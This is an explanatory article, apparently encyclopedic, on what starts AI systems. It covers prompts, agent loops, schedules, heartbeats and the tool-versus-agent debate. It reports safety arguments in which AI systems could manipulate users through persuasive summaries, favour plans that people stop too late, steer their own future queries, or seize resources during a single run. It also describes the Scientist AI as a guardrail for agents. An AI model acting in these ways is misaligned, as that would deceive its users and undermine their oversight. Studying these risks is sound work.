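# Query-driven activation versus self-initiated operation in AI systems

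## What starts an AI system: prompts, triggers, schedules and loops

An AI system is query-driven if it runs only when a person asks it to at that moment, and then stops. It is self-initiated if its own earlier output, or its own judgment that action is due, starts the work without a request at that moment. Chat windows made query-driven systems familiar to the public. A person types a question and reads the answer, and the system does nothing more until the next question. Companies now also sell assistants that run on a schedule, respond to incoming mail, or set the time of their own next run. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much this change matters, and following their disagreement requires knowing which part of a system does what.

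A run is one stretch of activity by an AI system, from the event that starts it, called the trigger, to the point where it stops. The trigger may be a person's request, a set time, an event outside the system, or a call from another program.

### One request, from keypress to last token

Most people use "the AI" to mean one part of the system, the large language model, which is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It computes only when another program calls it. Between calls, it is a set of numbers stored in a computer's memory.

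When a person pastes an email into a chat window, types "summarize this" and presses Enter, the chat program puts that message into a longer text called the prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user's message comes last in the prompt, after a system message, a list of tools and several sets of instructions that the user didn't write (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The program then sends the prompt to a server that handles many people's requests at once. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (2025) models such a server as a queue, with scheduling software that controls when each request gets its share of the hardware.

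The server turns the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases of computation. In the prefill phase, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In the decode phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token to generate the next. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) notes that the model's output at each step is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token from that distribution. The process ends when an end-of-sequence token comes up or the reply reaches a length limit. Software turns the tokens back into text as they arrive, so the reply appears on the screen bit by bit.

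Even a simple answer involves a loop. A 300-word summary takes several hundred passes through the model, and the serving software, not the person, starts each pass. Few people would say the system is acting unasked, because one keypress set off the whole series and the series has a built-in end.

The model keeps nothing after the last token, so each call starts the computation afresh. Chat products create an appearance of continuity by resending the earlier conversation with every new message, as *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Codex also resends the conversation, even though OpenAI offers a way to avoid it. Bolin concedes that the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, but says OpenAI wants every request to stand alone, partly for customers who do not allow it to retain their data. *Position*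 (2025), a paper on how language-model agents differ from ordinary ones, contrasts this approach with that of traditional agents, whose history consists of changes in an internal state. Picturing a chatbot as "waiting" for its user is therefore a little misleading, because only the software around the model waits.

### The agent loop

That surrounding software is the scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness". It is ordinary code that calls the model, gives it tools and determines whether to call it again. A tool here is any operation the scaffold can carry out at the model's request, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, with a tool's name and inputs, and other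 software carries it out.

An agent loop is a scaffold that feeds a model's output and the results of its actions back to it as the next input until a stopping condition is met. In Anthropic's version, every model reply includes a label giving the reason it stopped. While the label is "tool_use", the developer's program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Any other label ends the loop, whether it marks a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, puts the core of the loop at six lines of code, compared with thousands in a real harness, and describes feeding output back as input as the entire difference between a chatbot and an agent.

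Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building such agents, gives an example in which a person's prompt, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", starts four rounds of work. In the first round, the model requests a run of the test suite, and the scaffold runs it and returns three failures. In the second, the model requests the contents of two files. In the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all the tests pass. In the fourth, it reports that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because the model has requested no tool. If the developer had capped the loop at two rounds, it would have stopped before the edit. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model gives an output with no tool request, and Bolin observes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

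The scaffold calls the model again if the model's latest output passes a test. Continued operation therefore depends on both components, since the model stops after one reply without the scaffold's code, and a different reply can end the loop. Anthropic's remark that the model never runs anything is correct about the model, but little follows from it about the model and scaffold together. Some of the disagreement over whether AI systems "just sit there" arises because people are talking about different parts of the same system.

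Developers can also move the decision to continue outside their own program. For web searches, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so a single request may set off several searches, up to a fixed limit, without involving the developer's program. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes another feature, in which the user states a goal and a second model checks whether it has been met each time the first model would stop. If it has not, the work resumes. The user may also set a maximum number of attempts.

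### Three ways a run can begin

A person can ask an assistant with mailbox access to summarize their email. The scaffold calls the model, the model's output requests the unread messages, the scaffold fetches them, the model produces the summary, and the run ends. The test-fixing agent started in the same way, and it would still have been query-driven if the repair had taken all night. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) use "autonomy" for the ability to act without supervision and "proactivity" for deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. By these definitions, a system can be highly autonomous without being proactive.

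The same person can instead arrange for a summary every morning at 7. This takes a standing instruction, a prompt that a person stores once and a trigger later sets off, possibly many times. At 7 a clock program sends the instruction to the model, even if the person is asleep. Such products are common. Mistral AI's *Schedule tasks* suggests a digest of the week's unread mail every Monday morning. Events can also be triggers. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, an incoming Gmail message can start a run, optionally filtered by sender or subject, and a user's event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. Anthropic gives each of its cloud tasks an optional web address that another program, such as a monitoring tool that has detected a surge of errors, can call to start the task.

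A stored prompt can reach the model in the same form as a typed one, but a company may still treat the two differently. Anthropic specifies that a prompt fired by a trigger is "not live user input" and cannot serve as the user's consent to anything during the run. A triggered run shows only that someone with access to the account stored the prompt earlier. Even so, any actions taken through the user's linked accounts during the run appear under the user's name.

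The third possibility is that the system's own output or judgment sets off the next run. For example, if a user tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repeat a prompt but doesn't give an interval, the model chooses when to run next. According to Anthropic, it picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each round, shorter when something is about to finish and longer when nothing is pending. It can also end the series. If it does neither, the scaffold schedules one fallback run about 20 minutes later, and ends the series if that run doesn't schedule another. The whole series expires after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. An email assistant built this way might find at 7:00 that a customer wants an answer by 7:30 and schedule its next mailbox check for 7:05, a run that neither a user nor a fixed timetable had set.

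An assistant that writes a summary when it judges a message to be urgent must first check the messages, and something has to start that check. OpenClaw, an agent program reachable through messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, uses a heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to check whether anything needs doing. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login. The model receives a stored prompt that points it to a checklist, where a typical item is to scan the inboxes for anything urgent. The model then judges whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, it returns a fixed code word, the scaffold discards the reply, and the user never learns that a check took place. Otherwise, the scaffold can send the user an alert.

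Bui and Evangelopoulos would ask for more than this before calling an assistant proactive in the full sense. Writing about coding agents, they list four possible actions: notify the user, ask a question, draft something, or stay silent. The agent should choose the action *a* with the highest value of

E[U(*o*)] − Cost(*s*, *a*),

where U(*o*) is how useful the outcome *o* of that action would be to the user, E is the expected value, and Cost is the price of interrupting a person who is in state *s*, say in a meeting or deep in a piece of work. The agent should also learn both quantities from how that person responds. In the public documentation of five coding agents they found no clear account of any that computes the cost of interruption or treats silence as an explicit choice, and they classed four of the five as merely "scheduled". Documentation is thin evidence about how a product works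 inside. OpenClaw, which was not among the five, does have an explicit signal for silence, though its documentation describes no weighing of costs. Marketing language is looser still: Anthropic applies "proactive" to any loop that an event or a schedule starts with no human present, most of which Bui and Evangelopoulos would put in the scheduled class.

A run's originator is the last person whose act led to it, however many steps back. For the summary on request, this is the person at the keyboard. For the 7 o'clock summary, it is whoever stored the instruction, perhaps months earlier, and for the 7:05 check, it is whoever started the loop. A person can originate a series of runs without knowing it exists. For example, OpenAI warns that connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a weekly update that the user did not set up. OpenClaw users can also tell the agent to rewrite its own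 checklist when the list is out of date, and from then on the heartbeat starts runs whose instructions a model wrote.

### Three meanings of "reactive"

The literature on this subject uses the word "reactive" in three senses that are easy to confuse. In the debate on AI tools, it means "waits to be asked". Bui and Evangelopoulos use it this way to describe an agent that runs only when the developer starts an interaction and has no presence between requests. In agent theory, the branch of computer science that studies what makes a program an agent, a reactive system detects changes in its surroundings and responds in time. Elsewhere in computer science, a reactive program keeps interacting with its surroundings and need not end, unlike a transformational program, which takes an input, computes an output and ends.

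A heating controller shows how the meanings of "reactive" differ. Agent theorists call it reactive because it responds to a drop in temperature, and computer scientists call it reactive because it runs all winter, yet it never waits for a question. In contrast, a language model answering a single chat message starts only when asked, doesn't detect changes in the meantime, and stops once it has produced its output. A critic who calls chatbots "merely reactive" therefore means nearly the opposite of an engineer who calls an aircraft's control software "reactive". "Query-driven" avoids this ambiguity because it means only that a system runs when a person asks.

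### Tools, agents and six positions

AI safety researchers distinguish tools from agents because an agent that acts on its own to pursue goals may do harm that nobody ordered, while a tool only computes an answer and leaves the action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" for this reason. According to LessWrong's wiki, his example was Google Maps, which shows the driver a route but does not drive the car.

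There are six positions on what starts an AI system. The simplest is that a system which runs only when asked is a tool, and is safer for that reason. Many agent theorists hold that a program becomes an agent when it acts toward its goals without waiting for a request. Computer scientists who study reactive programs care more about whether a program ends or keeps interacting. Skeptics object that no computation starts itself, because every run has an outside cause. Others accept that a model by itself is query-driven, but argue that a simple loop turns it into a process that keeps itself going. Still others care little about the labels and value having a human start the system, as a safeguard.

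## The view that a system which runs only when asked is a tool

Calling a query-driven system a tool compares it to a hammer or a pocket calculator, and there are good reasons for the comparison. Between requests, a language model is a set of stored numbers and does nothing. Each run starts when a person asks for something, so people control when and how often the system runs. The request also limits the work. If someone asks for a summary of an email, the system produces the summary and the run ends. People can stop the system by no longer making requests, which some people value as a safeguard in itself.

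Some of these claims are more secure than others. The claim about idleness is close to fact for a bare model, although the software around the model can keep records from one run to the next. The claim about limits depends on the request. "Summarize this email" has an obvious end, "fix the failing tests" can take all night, and "make my company profitable" has no end that a program could detect. A person decides to start each of these runs, but the more open-ended the request, the less that decision determines what the system does.

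The best-known argument for building AI as a tool is Karnofsky's, and it draws the line somewhere else.

### Karnofsky's line between reporting and executing

Karnofsky made the argument in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making future AI safe. The dispute was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outdo people at every kind of intellectual work. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part of the critique in which he faults the Institute for assuming that an AGI would be an agent with goals. His example of an alternative was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the result. The program has no overall goal, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

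A year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had gone through the design step by step. Jaan Tallinn is a co-founder of Skype who took the Institute's worries seriously. In the pseudocode that Karnofsky sent him, the program first turns the user's input into a scoring function U. It then takes a fixed list *A* of possible actions, uses a fixed body of data *D* to predict the outcome of each one, and keeps the action with the highest score:

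best action = the *a* in *A* with the highest U(predict(*a*, *D*)).

The last line of the program reports that action to the user, along with its predicted consequences. An agent would run the same search, but its last line would execute the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the search from the last step in most or all modern software. For example, IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could speak its answer or display its top candidates with their scores.

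Karnofsky's tool and agent versions of Google Maps both start with the user's input, so that input cannot be what distinguishes a tool from an agent. If a clock program sent Google Maps a stored request every morning at 7, and the best route to work appeared before the driver asked, Google Maps would still be a tool by his definition. A program that drove the car would be an agent, even if it did so only on command.

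### Who starts and who executes

Sorting four familiar systems by both questions shows where the two criteria part ways.

| | The system reports | The system acts |
|---|---|---|
| A person starts the run | A route planner displays a route when a driver asks for one | Cruise control holds the car's speed after the driver switches it on |
| Nobody asks at that moment | A phone displays a storm warning that its owner did not request | A trading program places orders at a scheduled time |

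Both criteria classify the route planner as a tool and the trading program as something else, which may be why people treat them as the same criterion. They give opposite results for the storm warning and the cruise control. By Karnofsky's test, the storm warning comes from a tool, because the phone's owner decides what to do about it. If the test is only whether a person started the run, the cruise control is the tool, although it adjusts the throttle for hours without anyone reviewing what it does.

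Each criterion concerns a different kind of human control. The phone's owner can't choose when the warning appears but has full control over the response. The driver chooses when the cruise control starts and can stop it by braking, but does not control each small action in between. A system in the top left corner of the table leaves people both kinds of control, and the intuition that chatbots are safe is probably based on both.

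People can also give up control of a system in stages, first the check on its actions and then the decision to start it. In the comments on Karnofsky's full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described how this usually went at work. The administrator first wrote a program that answered a question. Once the answers proved reliable, the program got the power to act on them, and often it then became a daemon, a background process that runs without anyone asking. Learning to do this without damage had taken many errors, and surprises still happened.

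### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied similar thinking to a whole economy of AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could arrive as a large collection of services rather than as a single mind with goals of its own. Each service would perform some task, and one of those tasks would be developing new services. Together, the services could do everything people expect of an AGI, with agents as one kind of product among many.

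Drexler's example of a safe service is language translation. A superhuman translator might need vast knowledge of the world, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. He argues that developers can limit the task without limiting the knowledge, and that optimizing a system hard for a narrow task constrains what else it does. Developers can also restrict the resources and information it receives. Deadlines would also help, since a system that must finish a translation by noon with a fixed amount of hardware would gain nothing from a plan that produces results next year.

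These limits come from the task and depend very little on whether a person makes the request. A translator called by another program is as limited as one called by a person. Drexler expects AI services to automate much of AI research, with people guiding and monitoring the work from outside its central loop rather than starting each step. He concedes that such services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior in systems of services need further study. If that behavior emerged from many limited services working together, inspecting any one of them might not reveal it.

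### Oracles and the Scientist AI

An oracle AI is a system that only answers questions, which makes it the most literally query-driven of these proposals. Karnofsky did not want his tool confused with an oracle, because his tool had no goals and the oracles he had read about did. Some were hostile systems that people kept locked in a "box", and others had a built-in aim of answering helpfully. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who had co-written a paper on oracles, disagreed with Karnofsky. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) judged a superintelligent tool only slightly safer than a free agent and thought the oracle a more sensible design to pursue.

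Readers of these posts argued over whether an oracle might try to influence its later questions. An oracle that aimed to give accurate answers in general could gain by steering people toward questions that are easy to answer correctly. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* replied that the aim should cover only the question at hand, which would leave no motive to influence later ones. Under Armstrong's post, another commenter proposed a mathematical oracle that would receive a set of axioms and a statement to prove or disprove. It would return to its initial state after each problem, so it could not gather knowledge over many runs. As someone pointed out in reply, a system with only axioms to work from can discover only abstract mathematics.

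If a system is reset after every request, any plan it makes has to fit inside one run. A system with memory could pursue an aim across a thousand requests while still running only when asked, and each user would see only an ordinary question and answer.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make the absence of carry-over part of their design. Their "Scientist AI", a proposal led by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and estimates how probable *Y* is. In outline, it averages over the theories *T*, giving more weight to those that the data support:

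P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | data), summed over all *T*.

The calculation is stateless, so earlier queries don't affect it. Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals, and that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. They keep the intelligence, restrict the means to act, and try to eliminate the goals. Because a goal needs lasting state to keep track of it, they list "no persistent internal or external recurrence" among their measures against agency.

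The argument depends mostly on training, though. For any query, the world model implies one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Real training only approximates this, and Bengio and colleagues treat the remaining errors as an important subject for further research. They also worry about honest predictions that change what they predict, such as a published election forecast that sways voters. Their remedy is to ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

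The queries need not come from a human. One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate fell below a threshold. Software would have to submit these queries whenever the agent was working. Being queried by software would not make the Scientist AI any more of an agent by its designers' definition.

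A system that runs only when asked can also become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could bring this about, even inadvertently, by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. Tallinn made the same objection in 2011, and Karnofsky granted that adding such a loop would probably be trivial. Tallinn also expected competition to push groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for the next human interaction, and the essayist Gwern Branwen later centered his own argument on this pressure. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it irrelevant, because the first reckless owner to turn such a system on would probably win whether or not the system modified itself.

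### What can go wrong in a single run

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. According to LessWrong's wiki, he argued that a tool AI would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent, and that few leading thinkers on AGI had proposed one. Much of his reply doesn't concern who starts a run. But he did dispute the idea that software normally leaves decisions to people, since a computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without first displaying a suggestion. That weakens Karnofsky's appeal to ordinary software, though it doesn't show that a powerful AI should work the same way.

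Yudkowsky's account of how a system would search for plans bears on activation. Karnofsky's pseudocode checks every possible action, which no program can do for a hard problem. A real system would need shortcuts for finding promising plans, and it might have to invent them. People needed about 30 years of research and a cluster of computers to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. To improve on such work, a system would have to do original research and write its own programs between the user's question and the answer. In an earlier passage that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think", including how to plan what knowledge to acquire.

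Tallinn said that before anyone runs a powerful oracle, they must be sure that calculating the answer will not involve turning the whole planet into computing hardware. That harm would occur while the system was working on a single question, before it replied. He suggested asking the designers of any supposedly safe oracle what it would do with an extremely hard question, such as P = NP, the open problem of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. The designers would have to name the mechanism that keeps the computation free of harmful side effects.

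Karnofsky answered that his program had no authority to obtain hardware or data. Its data set, *D*, was fixed, and if more data would help, the program would report what it needed and why. At most, he would allow a small set of safe actions for collecting data, and would phase out human review as experience showed that the system worked. This is a good answer to Tallinn as long as the program really is isolated, because a program that cannot act cannot convert anything into hardware. But the protection comes from the isolation, and would be just as strong if a timer started the program. Current assistants often lack this isolation because they can search the web and use other tools before they reply. When they do, *D* is not fixed, and the model's own output helps determine what goes into it.

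Even a sealed search produces a report that someone has to understand. Armstrong expected the best plan for an ambitious goal to be a long list of emails, payments and computer commands that nobody could judge without a summary, so the user's safety would depend on how the program wrote the summary. He also argued that a plan people would abandon halfway could not score well, because it would never reach its goal. For example, people carrying out a plan to kill others one by one would grow suspicious after the first deaths and stop. The search would therefore favor plans that people do not want to stop until it is too late.

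How serious this is depends on what U measures. If the program scores what would happen if someone took action *a*, as in Karnofsky's formula, a persuasive report doesn't raise the score. If it scores what will happen after people read the report, its search will also favor persuasive reports. Drexler defends a separation of the first kind, but allows that competition may still favor systems with perversely appealing messages. The separation addresses deceptive wording better than Armstrong's point about plans. When *a* is a long project that people must carry out, a good prediction of its outcome includes whether they will give up, so plans they would never think to stop may still score highest.

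In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky said he did not mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents, but argued that a mistake in the mathematics does much the same damage whatever the builders call the system. Karnofsky told Tallinn that his own program, though it would wait for requests, would be enormously dangerous even if it worked exactly as intended, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to a program with a goal of its own.

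## The view that taking the initiative is what makes a program an agent

Karnofsky separated tools from agents by what a program does with its answer. Computer scientists had been arguing over the word "agent" since the 1990s because they wanted a name for a new kind of software, with examples ranging from email filters to air traffic control, and had to explain how it differed from ordinary programs. Many of them settled on initiative as the difference. Unlike an ordinary program, which runs when something calls it, an agent can act toward its goals without a call.

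### Four properties

The best-known definition comes from Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field. They passed on a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed their field in the same way that "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI. They worried that without some discussion the word would turn into noise. In what they called the weak notion of agency, an agent has four properties:

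- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it does more than respond to its environment, and pursues goals "by taking the initiative".

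A program can be pro-active in this sense even when something triggers its action. In one scene that Wooldridge and Jennings imagine, an email arrives with news that a conference has accepted a researcher's paper. The researcher's software assistant then looks into travel arrangements without being asked and presents the cheapest options. The email triggered this, but the assistant took the initiative in working out that the researcher would need a flight.

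### Why reacting is easy and balance is hard

Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter with the same title, explained why the properties are more demanding than they look. Reacting takes only a few rules. A thermostat turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if the temperature is fine. If S is the set of states that the environment can be in and A is the set of available actions, a purely reactive agent is a function

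action: S → A,

because only the present state matters. For agents in general, Wooldridge writes

action: S* → A,

where S* is the set of all sequences of states, so the agent's past can also affect what it does next.

Pursuing a goal is easy for a program too, at least when its environment doesn't change. Every procedure in a language such as Java has a goal, which is the effect its programmer intended, and it normally reaches that goal if the right conditions hold when it starts. A compiler, which translates a program into a form that a computer can run, works this way because the text doesn't change while it is being translated.

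A program that books flights has to deal with conditions that change while it works. The last seat may sell while the program is comparing fares, or the traveler may cancel the trip, and a fixed procedure would carry on regardless. The program has to notice such changes and sometimes drop its goal. But if it started over at every change in price, it would never book anything. Wooldridge compared these two failures to managers who stay with a doomed project and managers who keep switching projects. He considered balancing persistence with responsiveness to change one of the key problems in designing agents, and thought it was still essentially unsolved.

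Most of this difficulty comes after a run has started. A program could strike the balance perfectly and still wait for a person to ask for each flight.

### The payroll program that goes into a coma

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, went through ten definitions of "agent" and repeatedly tested them on a program that calculates a company's payroll. Some definitions made the payroll program an agent. One of these, from a leading AI textbook, covered anything that one could view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If input counts as perceiving and output as acting, every program qualifies as an agent.

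Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent more strictly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it will sense later. The payroll program doesn't qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until the next call, so it lacks temporal continuity. For Franklin and Graesser, a spell checker that runs on command is typically not an agent either, but one that does the same task by monitoring typing and correcting mistakes as they occur might be.

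Temporal continuity is easily confused with self-starting. Franklin and Graesser say that a software agent, "once invoked", typically runs until it decides to stop, so a person may start it. They also ask about a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month, but they don't give an answer. By their own test, the timer shouldn't do much to make the program an agent, because the program would still do one calculation and stop, and this month's paychecks would still have little effect on next month's input.

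The definition counts a thermostat as an agent, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a risk of defining anything. But this is a bigger problem than they acknowledged, because it conflicts with another property they give every agent. They say an agent is "goal-oriented" or "pro-active", meaning that it does not simply act in response to its environment, whereas a thermostat does only that.

### Autonomy from what?

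The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi thought people were using "autonomy" too loosely. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), he argued that autonomy is always autonomy from something, such as environmental stimuli or other agents that try to influence the system. He also separated executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, roughly the difference between choosing how to carry out a task and having motives of one's own.

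Castelfranchi returned to the subject in a commentary that Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) published in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*. He describes "goal autonomy" as being guided by internal motives, and contrasts it with following outside orders while having some freedom over how and when to carry them out. Choosing when to run therefore belongs to the lesser form of autonomy. The coding agent that picks the delay before its next check has freedom over timing, but it is still carrying out its user's instruction. By Castelfranchi's standard, a system can start its own runs and still have very little of the autonomy he cared about most.

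In a talk, Castelfranchi (2011) also denied that programs that only respond to stimuli are real agents. On this view, a real agent's behavior depends on its own representation of a goal, and the stimulus for its action is "in a sense" internal.

### Agents that say "Go" and "No"

In *Go to the Ant*, Parunak (1997) reached the same idea from the history of programming by asking what determines when each kind of software unit runs. The people who operated the computer decided when the earliest programs ran. A subroutine, a smaller block of code inside a program, runs when another part of the program calls it. An object, which bundles code with the data it works on, runs when it receives a message. An agent runs because of its own rules and goals. Parunak's formal definition gives each agent a process that runs "without being invoked from any outside entity". Of the definitions in this literature,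 it comes closest to making self-starting the only requirement for being an agent.

A program that is self-starting in Parunak's sense can still be very simple. His main example is a simulated ant with five rules, one of which makes it pick up food if it finds some and isn't already carrying any. Each rule fires whenever its condition holds. The ant runs without being called by anyone, but everything it does is a reaction or a random step.

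Odell (2002), in *Objects and Agents Compared*, drew the same contrast for software designers. An earlier version, ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001), describes agents as objects that can say "No" as well as "Go". "Go" means an agent can act on its own initiative, as the paint booths did in a General Motors factory that treated them as agents. When a booth had nearly finished a job, its software looked through a shared list of unpainted vehicles and bid for one, bidding more if the booth was already loaded with the right color. "No" means an agent can refuse a request, as when a shopping agent returns without a gift because none met its criteria. Programmers usually treat a refusal by an ordinary object as an error.

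Wooldridge thought refusal mattered because the agents in a system may belong to different organizations with different interests. The caller decides whether an object's code runs, whereas an agent that receives a request decides whether to act on it. He quotes the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." He also concedes that a programmer can write the same kind of decision into an object, so the difference lies in how objects and agents are usually designed.

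### A thermostat, a mail checker, a chat model and a coding agent

The definitions give odd results when applied to real systems. The mail checker in the table is xbiff, an old Unix daemon that watches a mailbox in the background and changes an icon when new mail arrives.

| | Responds to changes | Takes the initiative toward a goal | Keeps running | Can refuse a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, to temperature | No | Yes | No |
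| xbiff | Yes, to new mail | No | Yes | No |
| Chat model | Only to messages | Not between messages | No | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes, during a run | Yes, during a run | Until the task ends | Yes |

The theorists agree that the thermostat and xbiff are autonomous, since both work without anyone's direct intervention, but they disagree on whether that makes them agents. Wooldridge's chapter calls both of them agents, though not intelligent ones. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) uses the same two examples and says that neither is an agent, because neither is flexible enough. Wooldridge also co-wrote that paper, which suggests that the choice of word doesn't matter much. Autonomy requires very little, since even a program that only changes an icon has it.

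A chat model meets these standards much less well, although it is far more capable. Between calls it is inactive, like the payroll program, so it can't take the initiative then. Waiting for a call does not rule out reactivity, because Wooldridge and Jennings allow an agent's environment to consist of a user on the other side of a screen. There, a new message is a change and the reply is a timely response. The model misses only what happens outside the conversation. Its output also affects its later input, because people write their next message in light of the last reply, so it passes one of the two tests that the payroll program fails. It can also decline a request ("No"), but it can never start acting without one ("Go").

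The closest example in the older literature is MYCIN, a medical program that helped doctors treat blood infections. A doctor supplied the facts, and MYCIN gave advice in return. Wooldridge did not count it as an agent, because it had no sensors and did not act on patients or anything else. His reason is close to Karnofsky's reason for calling Google Maps a tool, and it concerns whether the program acts rather than whether it takes the initiative.

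The coding agent is harder to classify because it meets nearly all the criteria set by Wooldridge and by Franklin and Graesser during a run, but does nothing before the request or after the last step. While it works on a failing test, its edits change the results it gets back, and it may give up one repair and try another.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, argues that most current AI agents, like the coding agent, carry out many steps only after a request, an event or a schedule activates them from outside. Ferreira still counts the coding agent as an agent, one that acts on a person's behalf. Such systems generally lack the ability to judge whether anything needs doing, and if so when, which Ferreira calls the activation problem. A system that acts only when told can still meet Ferreira's minimum for being an agent, so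 initiative makes agency more complete but is not required for it. The paper reports no experiments, and its classification is a proposal about how to use words. But the classification fits the coding agent better than a rule that would count the same software as an agent during a run and as only a program a minute later.

### Matters of degree

The theorists themselves did not believe in a sharp line between agents and other programs, which is an obvious objection to using initiative to draw one. The ADTmag article says that autonomy comes in degrees, and that even an ant, which mostly reacts, shows a little initiative when it chooses to walk, rest or eat. Franklin and Graesser expected their definition to fail around the edges. They quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which calls the idea of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" rather than a way to divide up the world.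 Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. That description is useless, though not false, because everyone already understands how a light switch works.

They also did not offer the four properties as a test of safety, and none of the four measures how much damage a program could do. If running without a request is the standard, xbiff is more of an agent than a coding agent that has permission to delete a company's files. The fact that a chat model isn't an agent in the 1990s sense therefore doesn't show that it is safe.

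Proponents of this view claimed that it was useful in engineering. Jennings and colleagues argued that the power of agents comes from having all the properties together in one program. For example, if a central program assigns every vehicle to a paint booth, it has to rework the whole plan after a breakdown, whereas booths that bid for their own work can take over the work at once. Parunak made a similar case with arithmetic. A hundred agents with ten behaviors each require programmers to write only 1,000 behaviors, but since each agent can be doing any of its ten at any moment, the group has 10^100 possible combinations. Parunak counted this as an advantage because such a system can adapt to unplanned situations, but there are also too many combinations to check in advance.

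## The view that what matters is whether a program ends or keeps interacting

The payroll program that Franklin and Graesser declined to call an agent is also a standard example in research on proving that programs work correctly. Researchers in that field asked whether a program ends, rather than whether it takes the initiative, because a program that calculates a result and stops has to meet a different kind of requirement from one that keeps interacting with its surroundings.

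In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Amir Pnueli observed that the classical proof methods covered only programs with a distinct beginning and end. They left out operating systems and similar software, which people expect to run continuously and which stop only when something goes wrong. In *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (1985), David Harel and Pnueli named this class "reactive" and said it was particularly hard to describe. The classical methods covered the other class, transformational programs.

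Harel had met the difficulty while consulting for Israel Aircraft Industries, which was developing a fighter jet called the Lavi. In *Statecharts in the Making* (2009), he recalls asking the engineers what would happen if someone pressed a certain button. They found the answer in a two-volume document. He then asked whether it still held when an infrared missile had locked on to a ground target, and they found a different answer in the other volume. By the eighth or ninth such question, even the air force that had ordered the plane didn't know. Yet the team understood the plane's calculations far better than its responses to events, and could give the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target.

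### From final answers to histories

A transformational program is easy to specify, at least in principle, because only the relation between input and output matters. Pnueli (2007), in *Specifying Biological Systems as Reactive Systems*, gave the example of a program that adds up the first *x* odd numbers:

*y* = 1 + 3 + … + (2*x* − 1).

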